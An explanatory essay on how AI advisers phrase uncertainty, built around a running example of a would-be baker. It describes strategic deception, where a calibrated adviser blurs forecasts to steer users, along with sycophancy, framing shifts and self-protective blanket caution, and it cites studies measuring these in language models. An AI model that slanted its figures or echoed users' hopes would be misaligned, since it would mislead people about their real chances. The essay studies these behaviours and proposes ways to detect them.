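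## When an honest hedge becomes a nudge

If an AI adviser's stated chance of success puts someone off a risk worth taking, whether the adviser is at fault depends on why it chose that figure and wording.

### Hedges, nudges and recommendations

A hedge is a word, number or range that tells the listener how unsure the speaker is. It is honest when its strength matches the adviser's uncertainty, so it weakens as the evidence improves. An assistant that knows only that a user wants to open a bakery might say "about 35%, perhaps 20–50%". Once she has shown it her lease and a year of accounts from a market stall, it should usually be able to narrow the range.

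A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably moves people towards one option without removing options or changing incentives. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. An honest hedge can also be a nudge, because the definition concerns the effect on people, and an accurate phrase such as "it is not certain" can draw attention to failure. The hedge becomes dishonest when the adviser chooses its strength for its effect, for example by stretching the range to 10–60% because a frightening low end will keep the baker in her job.

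Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. On most accounts it is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits a weakness in it, and it often works only while it stays hidden. In a reasoned recommendation, by contrast, the adviser tells the user what it thinks she should do and gives reasons she can check and reject. An adviser that uses blanket caution attaches the same warning to every plan. This protects the adviser, which can always say afterwards that it warned her, but she learns nothing about her own bakery.

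| What the assistant might say | Kind of statement | What determines the wording |
|---|---|---|
| "About 35%, perhaps 25–45%. I haven't seen your lease, and the rent could change this a lot." | Honest hedge | What the assistant knows |
| "Remember that about two in three shops like this fall short." | Nudge | The effect it is likely to have on her |
| "I'd wait. You need a 40% chance to break even, and I estimate 35%." | Reasoned recommendation | Reasons she can check |
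| "Think how ashamed you'd be if it failed. Decide tonight." | Manipulation | A fear and a deadline that have nothing to do with the odds |
| "All businesses carry risk. Please consult a professional." | Blanket caution | The adviser's wish to avoid blame |

### How a calibrated adviser can still steer

A calibrated adviser can still slant its advice, even though outcomes should eventually expose one that exaggerates. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) studied an adviser that knows the true chances, cares what the listener does and must stay calibrated over the long run. They proved that this adviser can serve its own interests by giving the same figure to a mixture of strong and weak cases, as long as the figure matches the mixture's average success rate.

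Their simplest example is a place where the chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster who gives those probabilities is calibrated. A forecaster who says only 60% or 40% can also be calibrated, by saying 60% on two-thirds of the days with an 80% chance and one-third of the days with a 20% chance, and 40% on the rest. A forecaster who says 100% and 0% isn't calibrated, because some of the "100%" days stay dry. An adviser can therefore stay calibrated while revealing less than it knows, but not while claiming to know more.

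Blurring is enough to change what people do. Suppose 600 people ask about their business plans. Half have strong plans with a 70% chance of success, and half have weak plans with a 30% chance. Each person would gain $40,000 from success and lose $60,000 from failure. The break-even probability is therefore 60%, and each person goes ahead on hearing 60% or more. The table compares an honest adviser with an eager one that tries to get as many people as possible to go ahead.

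| | Honest adviser | Eager adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 300 people with strong plans hear | 70% | 60% |
| 300 people with weak plans hear | 30% | 60% (100 people) or 30% (200 people) |
| People who go ahead | 300 | 400 |
| Successes among them | 210 | 240 |
| Their total expected gain | $3 million | $0 |
| Brier score for all 600 forecasts | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The eager adviser is perfectly calibrated. Of the 400 people who hear 60%, 240 succeed, and of the 200 who hear 30%, 60 would have succeeded. But the share of people who go ahead rises from half to two-thirds. The extra 100 people have weak plans and lose an average of $30,000 each, which cancels the total gain of the 300 people with strong plans, who average $10,000 each. Without advice, people who knew only that half of such plans succeed would not have gone ahead and would have gained nothing, so the forecasts are worth nothing to the group.

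An adviser that wants to avoid blame can do the same in reverse. Suppose 600 bakers have the same mix of plans and 40% break-even probability as in the running example, but open only if they hear a figure above 40%. A cautious adviser can say "40%" to everyone with a weak plan and to a third of those with strong ones. Of those 400 people, 160 would succeed, so the figure is accurate for the group. The number who open falls from 300 to 200, and each of the 100 bakers wrongly discouraged gives up an expected gain of $30,000. As a group, the 600 again do no better than if they had received no advice and all opened.

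Neither adviser is honest in the ordinary sense. The eager one tells 100 people 60% when it believes 30%, and it keeps its overall record calibrated by telling 300 people 60% when it believes 70%. Honesty applies to each statement, so a calibrated record doesn't make the adviser honest. Understating three other people's chances by ten points each doesn't help the person with a weak plan whose chances it overstated by thirty.

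The Brier score is slightly worse for the eager adviser because blurring lowers resolution. But an outsider who sees only a score of 0.23 can't tell whether the adviser blurred its forecasts or honestly couldn't separate the plans any better. A developer has a better chance of finding out, because it can compare the probabilities a model gives users with the model's estimates for the same plans when nobody is making a decision.

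A self-interested forecast may even sound more modest than an honest one. Jain and Perchet describe an imaginary finance app that can determine each day whether the chance of a good market is 5% or 95%. The app benefits from a reputation for precision, but also from unsure users spending longer on it to look for more information. Among calibrated strategies, the best one for the app is to announce 15% and 85%. To keep those figures accurate, it has to announce 85% on one in nine of the days when the true chance is 5%. A user might admire the app for avoiding extreme claims, although the milder figures are meant to keep her on it longer.

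Users who judge an adviser by its long-run record can do worse still. In another of Jain and Perchet's examples, the listener has no view about what each message means and responds in whatever way has worked best so far. The adviser uses two messages consistently for the first half of the interaction, then swaps their meanings. The listener takes a long time to adjust, and the adviser gets an average payoff of about 2.6, compared with 2 for the best calibrated strategy. Users could likewise learn little from an assistant's good five-year record if the developer had since retrained it to pursue something else.

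These are mathematical results about an adviser with a goal, and they don't show that any AI system behaves this way. But an assistant could end up doing something similar without a hidden plan. If its developer rewarded both calibrated figures and replies that pleased users, training might favour forecasts that stay accurate on average but make bad news less clear.

### What happens when miscalibration is costly

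An obvious response is to punish advisers whose figures turn out wrong. Guo and Shmaya (2021) begin *Costly miscalibration* with a real case of wrong figures. The property website Redfin labelled some listings "hot homes", meaning that each had at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya tracked 2,150 of these homes in Cook County, Illinois, and only 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time. The data cover one county over two weeks in 2018, but the sample is far too large for bad luck to explain the gap.

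They then model a platform that profits whenever a customer buys and incurs a penalty that grows with the gap between its stated chances and the true ones. Customers see the forecast but not the method behind it, and they wouldn't buy without good news. If there were no penalty, the platform would always send whichever forecast sells best, so customers would ignore every forecast.

A high penalty makes the forecasts believable, but it doesn't make the platform reveal everything it knows. The platform's best strategy is to stay calibrated while recommending enough bad products along with the good ones that a customer who hears "buy" is indifferent between buying and not buying. The eager adviser's 60% leaves people who need 60% to break even equally indifferent. Earlier economic models of lying predicted full disclosure when the penalty for lying is high, but in those models the speaker had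 to name a definite outcome and couldn't avoid the penalty by stating a vague probability.

With a low penalty, the platform makes more extreme claims and customers respond to them less reliably. Extreme claims help because they are easier to disprove. Guo and Shmaya cite Airbnb's "superhosts", who are supposed to cancel fewer than 1% of bookings. A guest whose host cancels has good reason to doubt the label after hearing of another recent cancellation.

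In one of their numerical examples, a tougher penalty benefits the platform but not its customers. A quarter of the products are good, and a customer gains as much from a good product as she loses from a bad one. The platform says "0%" about half of the products and "50%" about the rest. At one level of penalty, customers who hear "50%" buy half of the time. If the penalty doubles, they buy every time, so the platform's sales double, but the customers still gain nothing on average.

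Guo and Shmaya model a single platform and describe the outcome that is best for it, so customers could do better with competition or a second opinion. Still, the result should worry anyone who hopes to make AI advice safe by testing calibration alone. A developer would do better to train and test with a measure such as the Brier score, which also penalizes a forecaster for withholding what it knows.

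### Three views of good advice

Even an assistant that reports its estimates exactly has to choose how to order and frame them and how much detail to give. People who have thought about advice disagree on what should guide those choices.

Thaler and Sunstein argue that no presentation is neutral, so an adviser should choose a helpful one. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and if it puts fruit there, people can still choose cake. Similarly, the assistant has to mention either the 35% who succeed or the 65% who fail first. The lung cancer experiment showed that such a choice can change decisions, and an adviser who ignores these effects will still cause them. On this view, the assistant should pick the wording most likely to lead the user to the decision she would make with plenty of time and a clear head. Since many business owners believe the odds don't apply to them, the assistant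 would start with the failures.

The bakery example shows the difficulty with this. Suppose that half of the people who hear 35% have a break-even probability of 50% and the other half 20%, and that success is worth $100,000 more than failure to all of them. If gloomy wording dissuades someone from starting the business, she saves $15,000 on average if her break-even probability is 50%, but misses out on $15,000 if it is 20%. The assistant usually doesn't know which kind of user it is talking to. A gloomy bank manager affects a few dozen clients, and a cheerful colleague may balance him out, but a popular assistant could push millions of people in the same direction.

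Some presentations also push the user less than others. "Of 100 shops like this, about 35 would pass your test and 65 wouldn't" gives both the success and failure frames. Thaler and Sunstein could fairly reply that this is still a well-chosen presentation. Their argument would then support choosing carefully among wordings that give the same information, but it would give little support for pushing the user toward a choice.

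A different view is that the assistant should give the chances and leave the choice to the user. The assistant may know more about survival rates, but only the baker knows what running her own shop is worth to her and how badly a loss would hurt, and she has to live with the result. An adviser with no preference about what she does also has no motive to lump strong plans together with weak ones. It would tell her the chances of passing her test, of staying open on less pay and of closing, and show her how to work out her own break-even probability.

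But an adviser that leaves out its opinion still influences her by choosing whether to report one year or five, and whether success means surviving or matching her old salary. Many people also struggle with the arithmetic. A user who asks "should I do it?" and gets three percentages may feel the assistant has dodged the question, and sometimes she will be right. Refusing to give an opinion can protect the adviser just as blanket caution does.

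On the remaining view, an adviser with an opinion should state it and give its reasons. An opinion the adviser tries to hide can still show in its tone, choice of examples and number of warnings, where the user can't argue with it. If the assistant says "I wouldn't open yet, because 35% is below the 40% you need, and you would learn more from a three-month market stall", the baker can challenge each part. She can reply that she would pay a good deal to leave her office job, which lowers the 40% she needs, or that she has already run a stall.

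People may follow the recommendation and skip the reasons, much as many people in the film experiments accepted the AI's wrong answers. The stated reasons may also differ from what produced the recommendation. And any recommendation includes a judgment about what matters to the user, which may be the assistant's guess.

For the bakery, the best answer probably takes the chances from the second view and adds a recommendation that depends on what success and failure are worth to her. The assistant would give the three percentages and then say, "If a failure would cost you about $40,000 and a success would be worth about $60,000, I'd wait. If success is worth more than about $75,000 to you, I'd open." At about $75,000, her break-even probability falls to 35%. This answers her question and leaves the judgment about value to her. It works less well for someone in distress or in a hurry, who may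 hear only "I'd wait".

### Tests for a slanted hedge

Users and developers can check for slanted advice without waiting five years. The most direct check is whether the hedge changes with the evidence. The baker can ask about her plan, then add facts that should matter, such as a signed contract with two hotels or rent twice as high as she first said. Blanket caution fails this check because the warning stays the same whatever she adds.

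A developer can also use the check to catch the eager adviser. An honest adviser gives strong plans 70% and weak plans 30%, a gap of 40 points. The eager adviser gives strong plans 60% and weak plans an average of 40%, a gap of only 20 points. It also gives different answers to people with identical weak plans. Because language models' answers vary between conversations anyway, a developer would need many repetitions to tell whether those differences come from eagerness or ordinary variation.

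Users can also ask whether the assistant hedges every option by the same standard. If it attaches five warnings to the bakery and none to the job, it has assumed without checking that staying is safe. The hedges don't have to be equally long, because she and the assistant may know much more about her job than about a shop she hasn't opened. But the assistant should be able to estimate the chance, with a range, that she will still earn her present salary in five years if she stays.

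The advice should also stay consistent when the question is reworded. If the assistant gives the shop a 35% chance of success, it should give about a 65% chance of failure, by the same criterion, when she asks about failure instead. It should give much the same answer if she says the plan belongs to a friend, or if she sounds hopeful in one conversation and worried in another. If the recommendation changes while the facts stay the same, something other than the evidence is influencing it. Passing this check doesn't prove much, however, since consistent answers can still be wrong.

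The last test is whether the adviser could tell the user why it chose its wording without undermining the advice. Suppose it told the baker, "I mentioned the failures first because most people overrate their own chances." She may find this a little patronising, but she can decide that she isn't overconfident and adjust. If it told her, "I said 60% because you wouldn't have gone ahead if I'd said 30%," she would stop believing the figure. This test is probably the best way to separate a defensible nudge from manipulation. Asking a chatbot to explain its wording is less useful, since its explanation may be plausible but wrong. Developers can answer better because they know what they rewarded in training.

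### What developers say they want

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the models should be open about what they know and don't know, and help users make their own decisions. An update that August had added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. These instructions favour hedges that follow the evidence, but a model could be open about its limits in general and still give the wrong figure for one bakery.

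OpenAI's position on steering falls between leaving the choice to the user and recommending openly. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants is substituting its own judgment for theirs. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help her reflect, as when she is about to send an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. This limits how far an assistant could follow Thaler and Sunstein, because it would have to predict her "clear-headed" decision to choose the wording that leads to it.

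Two of OpenAI's examples resemble the tests for rewording and disclosure. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one in which a user wants help comparing job offers. The model may consider that she once said she liked predictable hours, if it shows her this assumption and lets her correct it. In the other, which thezvi quotes, a user who has called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model shouldn't quietly slant its answer to match. Infobae explains that users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from a guess about what they would like to hear. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't treat a baker's excitement as a request for an optimistic forecast.

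A user might also ask for a nudge. Suppose the baker tells the assistant in January to talk her out of any plan with less than a 40% chance of success, and in June she asks for help signing a lease for a plan with a 35% chance. Thezvi describes OpenAI's rule for such conflicts using the example of a user trying to stop ordering sweets. The model should follow the later instruction if the user explicitly overrides the earlier one, and check first if the user doesn't mention it. Thezvi thinks people should be able to make their earlier instructions harder to override. For a lease, the check seems about right, because the baker may have learned something since January and needs only a reminder of what she asked for.

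Anthropic takes a somewhat different approach in its January 2026 constitution for Claude. Thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules for action. It is still fairly specific about calibration, saying that Claude should avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has. That would rule out the eager adviser's 60% for a weak plan, even if the overall record came out right. Anthropic also wants Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and treats any influence Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. It wants Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, partly because an assistant that talks to so many people could have an outsized effect if it pushed them all towards its own views. It also counts unnecessary warnings and deliberately vague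 answers as faults, so blanket caution isn't a safe default.

Both documents describe the companies' goals. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec, CNA reports. Thezvi complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The bakery is a hard case because giving an accurate figure, being kind and respecting the user's choice can each lead to a different reply.

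An assistant could also say exactly what it believes and still steer the user by choosing what to find out. If it never asks bakers about their rent or experience, it may not be able to tell strong plans from weak ones, and can honestly give all of them a 50% chance. Every baker with a 40% break-even probability would then open, including those whose real chance is 30%. A baker can guard against this by asking which missing facts would change her figure most and supplying them.

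## Tests of whether AI advice shifts with wording and with the user's hopes

A baker can reword her question and see whether the assistant's answer changes. Researchers have done the same with thousands of prompts, keeping the facts the same but varying how the prompt described the odds, what the user said she believed, or who she said she was.

### The same chance as success or as failure

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models change their recommendations when a prompt gives the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. The test, FrameBench-HPS, contains 240 invented decisions about health, money, education or careers, and legal disputes. In one, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of her $20,000 savings into a friend's start-up. One version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome,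 another gives a 40% chance that it will not, and a third uses more neutral wording. Each decision appears in all three wordings with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success, which makes 2,880 prompts. The models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk from 1 to 5.

Switching the wording from success to failure changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. Almost all of these changes (98%) were into or out of "uncertain", and only 0.63% of cases reversed between "yes" and "no". With the failure wording, 1,301 cases moved from "uncertain" to "no" and 681 from "yes" to "uncertain", which together make up 92% of the changes. The models' recommendations therefore became more cautious when the wording was about failure, much as people's often do. A user may look for more information after an "uncertain" but drop the plan after a "no".

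The models also rated the same decision as riskier when the prompt described failure rather than success. The difference was 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but only 0.11 points when it was 80%. Three people who didn't know which version each model had read rated 140 pairs of replies on five-point scales. They thought the replies to failure wording presented the action as riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and gave more direct guidance (3.55 against 3.23), but found no clear difference in how certain the replies sounded. The raters agreed only moderately.

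| Model | Recommendation changed | Direct yes–no reversal | Rise in risk rating under failure wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.3% | 2.0% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.2% | 0.2% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024, raises the average considerably. Across the other six models, the recommendation changed in about 27% of cases. Only one of those six, Claude Sonnet 4.6, came out in 2026, so these rates may not apply to the assistants people use now.

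The ranking of the models is also uncertain. In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the decisions in a more conversational style and gave them to three of the models. This time Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its recommendation in 32% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14%. They also gave each prompt to the models three times to measure random variation. Recommendations differed 7% of the time between repeats of the same prompt and 34% of the time between the success and failure versions, so random variation can't explain most of the effect.

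Zhang and colleagues then replaced both versions with one standard sentence that gave the chances of both success and failure. The share of recommendations that changed fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. This fall was almost guaranteed, because the two prompts now contained the same sentence, and the remaining 6.7% is about what random variation would produce. Telling the models to rely on the underlying probabilities and ignore the wording lowered the share only to 22.8%. A user would therefore do better to state both chances herself than to ask the assistant to ignore her wording. But the standard sentence always mentioned success first, so it could still bias all the answers in the same direction.

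The test can't show which recommendations were right, because most of the prompts didn't give enough detail about what the user stood to gain or lose. Responding to the wording may also have been partly reasonable, since a user who writes about failure may be more worried about it. An assistant that assumes this should tell the user, because she may have copied the phrase from her accountant.

### When the user says what she believes

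Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user believes or hopes. It is difficult to measure because the user's opinion can also be evidence. If a baker says she is confident in her plan, she may know something about it that she hasn't mentioned, so raising the forecast a little could be sensible.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model gives extra weight to the user's opinion by asking for the same probability in three ways. The model first receives a piece of evidence and no opinion. Then it reads that a named person believes the outcome will happen because of that evidence. Finally, the user says "I believe" the same thing. The user has no more information than the named person, so if the model's probability moves further towards the belief when the user holds it, the extra movement is hard to justify.

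The method also checks the model's answers against Bayes' rule, the formula that LEAP uses to update a starting probability on new evidence. Suppose the assistant gives the bakery a 35% chance and then learns about the supply contract with two hotels. It estimates that 60% of shops that succeed would have such a contract, compared with 30% of those that fail. The contract is twice as common among successes, so by the assistant's own figures the new chance should be 52%.

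If the assistant gives 52% when nobody offers an opinion, 54% when "Anna" expects success and 65% when the baker does, the 11-point difference between the last two answers comes from whose opinion it is. This method uses Bayes' rule only to work out what the contract justifies, and measures the effect of whose opinion it is by comparing the baker's with Anna's.

Atwell and colleagues asked models to judge how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was socially acceptable. They tested small open models from Meta, Mistral AI and Microsoft, along with two inexpensive commercial ones. The table shows how each model's average shift, measured in log odds, would change a 35% forecast.

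| Model | No opinion | Another person expects success | The user expects success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 34% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% | 33% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 41% | 51% |
| Phi-4 14B | 35% | 39% | 42% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 43% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 37% | 39% |

Every model's answers shifted towards the user's opinion, and shifted more than when the opinion was someone else's. A shift like GPT-4o mini's would take the forecast past the baker's break-even probability of 40%, although nearly all of that shift also occurred with another person's opinion. The newest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, shifted least.

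The sizes of these shifts are uncertain. When Atwell and colleagues sampled each answer five times, the shift for Llama 3.2 1B fell by more than half, while GPT-4o mini's grew. The first column is also an imperfect baseline, because its prompts, which contain no opinion, told the model to suppose that the evidence was true, while the others mentioned it only as somebody's reason for a belief. Comparing the last two columns avoids this problem, because those prompts differ only in who holds the opinion.

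Agreeing with the user sometimes moved a model's answer closer to the figure given by Bayes' rule. The user's opinion usually increased the error if the model had already adjusted too much for the evidence, and usually reduced it if the model had adjusted too little, though only because the model was agreeing with the user and not because it was weighing the evidence better. The models also used evidence poorly when the user gave no opinion, with answers that typically missed the figure implied by their own estimates by 20 to 45 percentage points.

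Atwell and colleagues reduced the shift in Llama 3.2 1B by training it on answers that followed Bayes' rule. But after one version of the training, the model also moved a long way towards another person's opinion, which was the main reason it no longer favoured the user much.

The bakery differs from these tasks because the baker knows more about her plan than a stranger would. She also has more reason to be hopeful, so an assistant that hears "I'm sure this will work" should ask why she is sure. If her reason is the hotel contract, the assistant should adjust the forecast for the contract and not adjust it again for her confidence.

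### How she phrases the belief

The way a user expresses an opinion also matters. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions, with and without a suggested answer. They phrased the suggestions in 21 ways, varying factors such as how sure the user was and where the answer came from.

When the user suggested no answer, the models were right about 57% of the time. Accuracy fell to 28%, by far the largest drop, when the user introduced a wrong answer with "we think". Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 points. A user who said she was "not very sure" had the least influence. Whether the user claimed to be an expert or said she would be evaluating the reply made almost no difference.

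The "we think" result probably overstates sycophancy, because the full prompt told the model "We think the answer is X" and then asked "What do we think the answer is?" The literal answer to that question is X. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may have changed the task.

Following the user sometimes improved the models' answers. On average across topics, wrong suggestions made the models abandon 20% of the answers they would have got right, while correct suggestions fixed 53% of the answers they would have got wrong. Larger models were better at resisting wrong suggestions. All the models were most easily swayed on the hardest questions, which is a reason for concern about five-year forecasts, since nobody knows the answer yet. But the study covered only facts that could be looked up, so it doesn't show how far a baker's hopes would move a forecast.

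### When the percentage and the advice disagree

Suppose the baker tells the assistant that she needs a 40% chance of success to break even, and it replies that she has a 35% chance and should go ahead. Research on how models act on their own confidence can help explain why the assistant's advice doesn't match its estimate.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let ten models decide whether to answer a question or decline. A right answer earned one point, declining scored zero, and a wrong answer lost the number of points set as a penalty in the prompt. By the break-even formula, a model facing a penalty of 10 should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. Yet the models almost never declined, even when the penalty was 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, GPT-5 mini stated an average confidence of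 67% when the penalty was 10 or more. Only 26% of its decisions matched the result of applying the formula to its stated confidence. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer had almost no effect.

Wang and colleagues then applied the formula on the models' behalf, declining a question whenever the stated confidence was too low. GPT-5 mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, improved from −0.54 to −0.09. They take such gains as evidence that the stated confidence contained useful information the models hadn't acted on. However, declining every question would have scored zero, which is better than any of the ten models scored on this exam even with the formula. Much of the gain may therefore have come from answering less often.

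Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave four models multiple-choice questions, first without the option to decline and then with it. A model's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second. In one model, Google's Gemma 3, they also strengthened or weakened the internal activity associated with confidence. Strengthening it made the model decline less often, and weakening it made the model decline more often.

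Differences between the tests may explain the conflict. Kumaran and colleagues encouraged caution by telling models that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". They also left a fifth model out of their analysis because it declined to answer only 4% of the time. In another round, they told models to decline when their confidence fell below a stated threshold, and the models used their confidence to do so. Wang and colleagues gave models only the penalty, so the models had to work out the threshold themselves. Some models may be able to apply a threshold but not calculate one from gains and losses.

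The strongest models seem to do better at both. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, a party game called Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions called for a probability and others for a decision, with the decision rules stated in equivalent forms. For example, acting when the chance is above 33% is the same as treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm.

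For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder could predict most of the answers from one estimated degree of belief per case, and the stated probabilities measured that belief well. Changing to an equivalent form of the rule affected these models much less than weaker ones. So the mismatches that Wang and colleagues found may be less common in the best current assistants.

A recommendation could also differ from the percentage because the model used information that the percentage leaves out. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a way to check for this. Researchers take cases in which a model states the same probability and test whether its decisions still help predict what happens. If they do, the stated probability leaves out some of the information the model used. Smolin and Wilder found little sign of this in capable models.

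If a capable assistant gives the baker 35% and still tells her to open, it is therefore unlikely to have a better forecast that it hasn't stated. It may have compared 35% with her 40% threshold incorrectly, or assumed that running her own shop is worth more to her than she said. She should ask what gain and loss the recommendation assumes, and compare the percentage with her threshold herself.

An answer's tone is a less reliable guide than its number. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. One of them, QwQ-32B, solved 87% of a set of mathematics competition problems but only 11% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Yet the decisiveness of its written reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.75 to 0.55. Gani and colleagues also compared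 the wording with three estimates of the models' internal confidence and often found a poor match. The three estimates disagreed, so the size of the mismatch is unclear.

Percentages can contradict each other too. Suppose an assistant gives a bakery a 55% chance of being open in five years and a 50% chance of being closed. Someone who accepted both figures would think it fair to pay $55 for a bet that returns $100 if the bakery is open, and $50 for a bet that returns $100 if it is closed. Exactly one bet would pay out, so they would lose $5 whatever happened. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports a search for Dutch books in a model's answers to 14 related questions about a stock, repeated for 100 combinations of stock and date. In 48 of the 100, bets against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B would have guaranteed a profit of at least 0.1% of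 the amount staked. The average profit was 0.2%, so these contradictions were usually small.

### Advice that depends on who is asking

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the simulated-lifetime study that MIT Sloan announced. GPT-5.2 recommended putting a larger share of savings into stocks when men wrote the prompts than when women did. To find out why, the researchers randomly added labels such as "I am a man" to prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender.

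About two-thirds of the gap between men and women in recommended holdings of diversified stock funds came from differences in what they wrote. The other third came from the gender label, since the same prompt led to a higher recommendation when it appeared to come from a man. The gap in recommended riskier holdings, such as cryptocurrency and individual stocks, came entirely from what people wrote. Adding a label for the user's race had essentially no effect. The main results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra.

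Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, puts the gender gap at roughly $50,000, or 4% of wealth at age 60, for someone who followed the advice throughout life. The gap between experienced and inexperienced users was larger. People who had never used AI for financial advice wrote prompts that led the AI to recommend saving less, and following that advice would leave them with almost $100,000 less at age 60 than experienced users.

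An adviser is often right to respond to what people write. Women's prompts were more likely to mention "family" and "grocery", and men's to mention "growth" and "crypto", so part of the gap may reflect what they wanted from their savings. The effect of the label is harder to defend, because nothing else in the prompt changed. Choukhmane told Vereckey that this effect could come from reasonable inferences about how circumstances differ by gender, or from biases in the training data. Ideally, he would like models to tell users when they make such inferences.

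Other researchers have published examples in which the difference between advice to men and women is hard to justify. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) includes advice telling a man to save six months of expenses for emergencies and a woman to save at least three. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) finds that, in its examples of investment advice, answers for women generally contained safer investments and more suggestions to consult a professional. These examples show that a model can give such advice, but not how often it does. The studies also concern savings and investments, so they don't show whether an assistant would give a man and a woman different chances of success for the same bakery.

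### Steering, inconsistency and intent

Inconsistent advice becomes steering when it moves predictably towards one option for reasons other than the evidence. The failure wording in FrameBench-HPS, the user's opinion in BASIL and the gender label in the financial study each moved the output in a consistent direction. The disagreements between replies to an identical prompt, and the contradictions between stock forecasts, make a figure less reliable, but there is no evidence that they favour a particular choice. The models were also consistently reluctant to decline questions, but that isn't the same as steering a user towards a particular answer.

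These tests found some consistent shifts in what the models wrote, but none measured whether people went on to make different decisions. In FrameBench-HPS and BASIL, the influence on the model came from the user's own message. A baker may get a more cautious reply if she is nervous and writes about failure, or a higher percentage if she is hopeful, and she could mistake a reflection of her own mood for independent advice.

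A shift in output doesn't show that the model intends to influence anyone. A model might move towards the user's opinion because people rated agreeable replies highly during its training, because it treats the opinion as evidence, or because people in its training text often agree with each other. A model that was trying to influence the user could produce the same numbers. Atwell and colleagues therefore make claims only about the probabilities that models state, not about what causes them.

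Researchers could test whether an assistant has a goal of steering users by varying whether a higher forecast could change the user's decision. Suppose an assistant is trying to get people to open shops. It has a reason to raise a 35% forecast for a baker who needs a 40% chance of success to break even, but not for one who needs only 20%, because she would open anyway. An assistant that echoes hopeful users would raise the forecast for both. If the forecast rose only when it could change the decision, and this held across new situations and wordings, a goal would explain the pattern better than echoing would. Smolin and Wilder use similar reasoning when they test whether attributing a belief to a model helps predict its answers to new questions. None of the studies, including theirs, tested for a goal of persuading the user.
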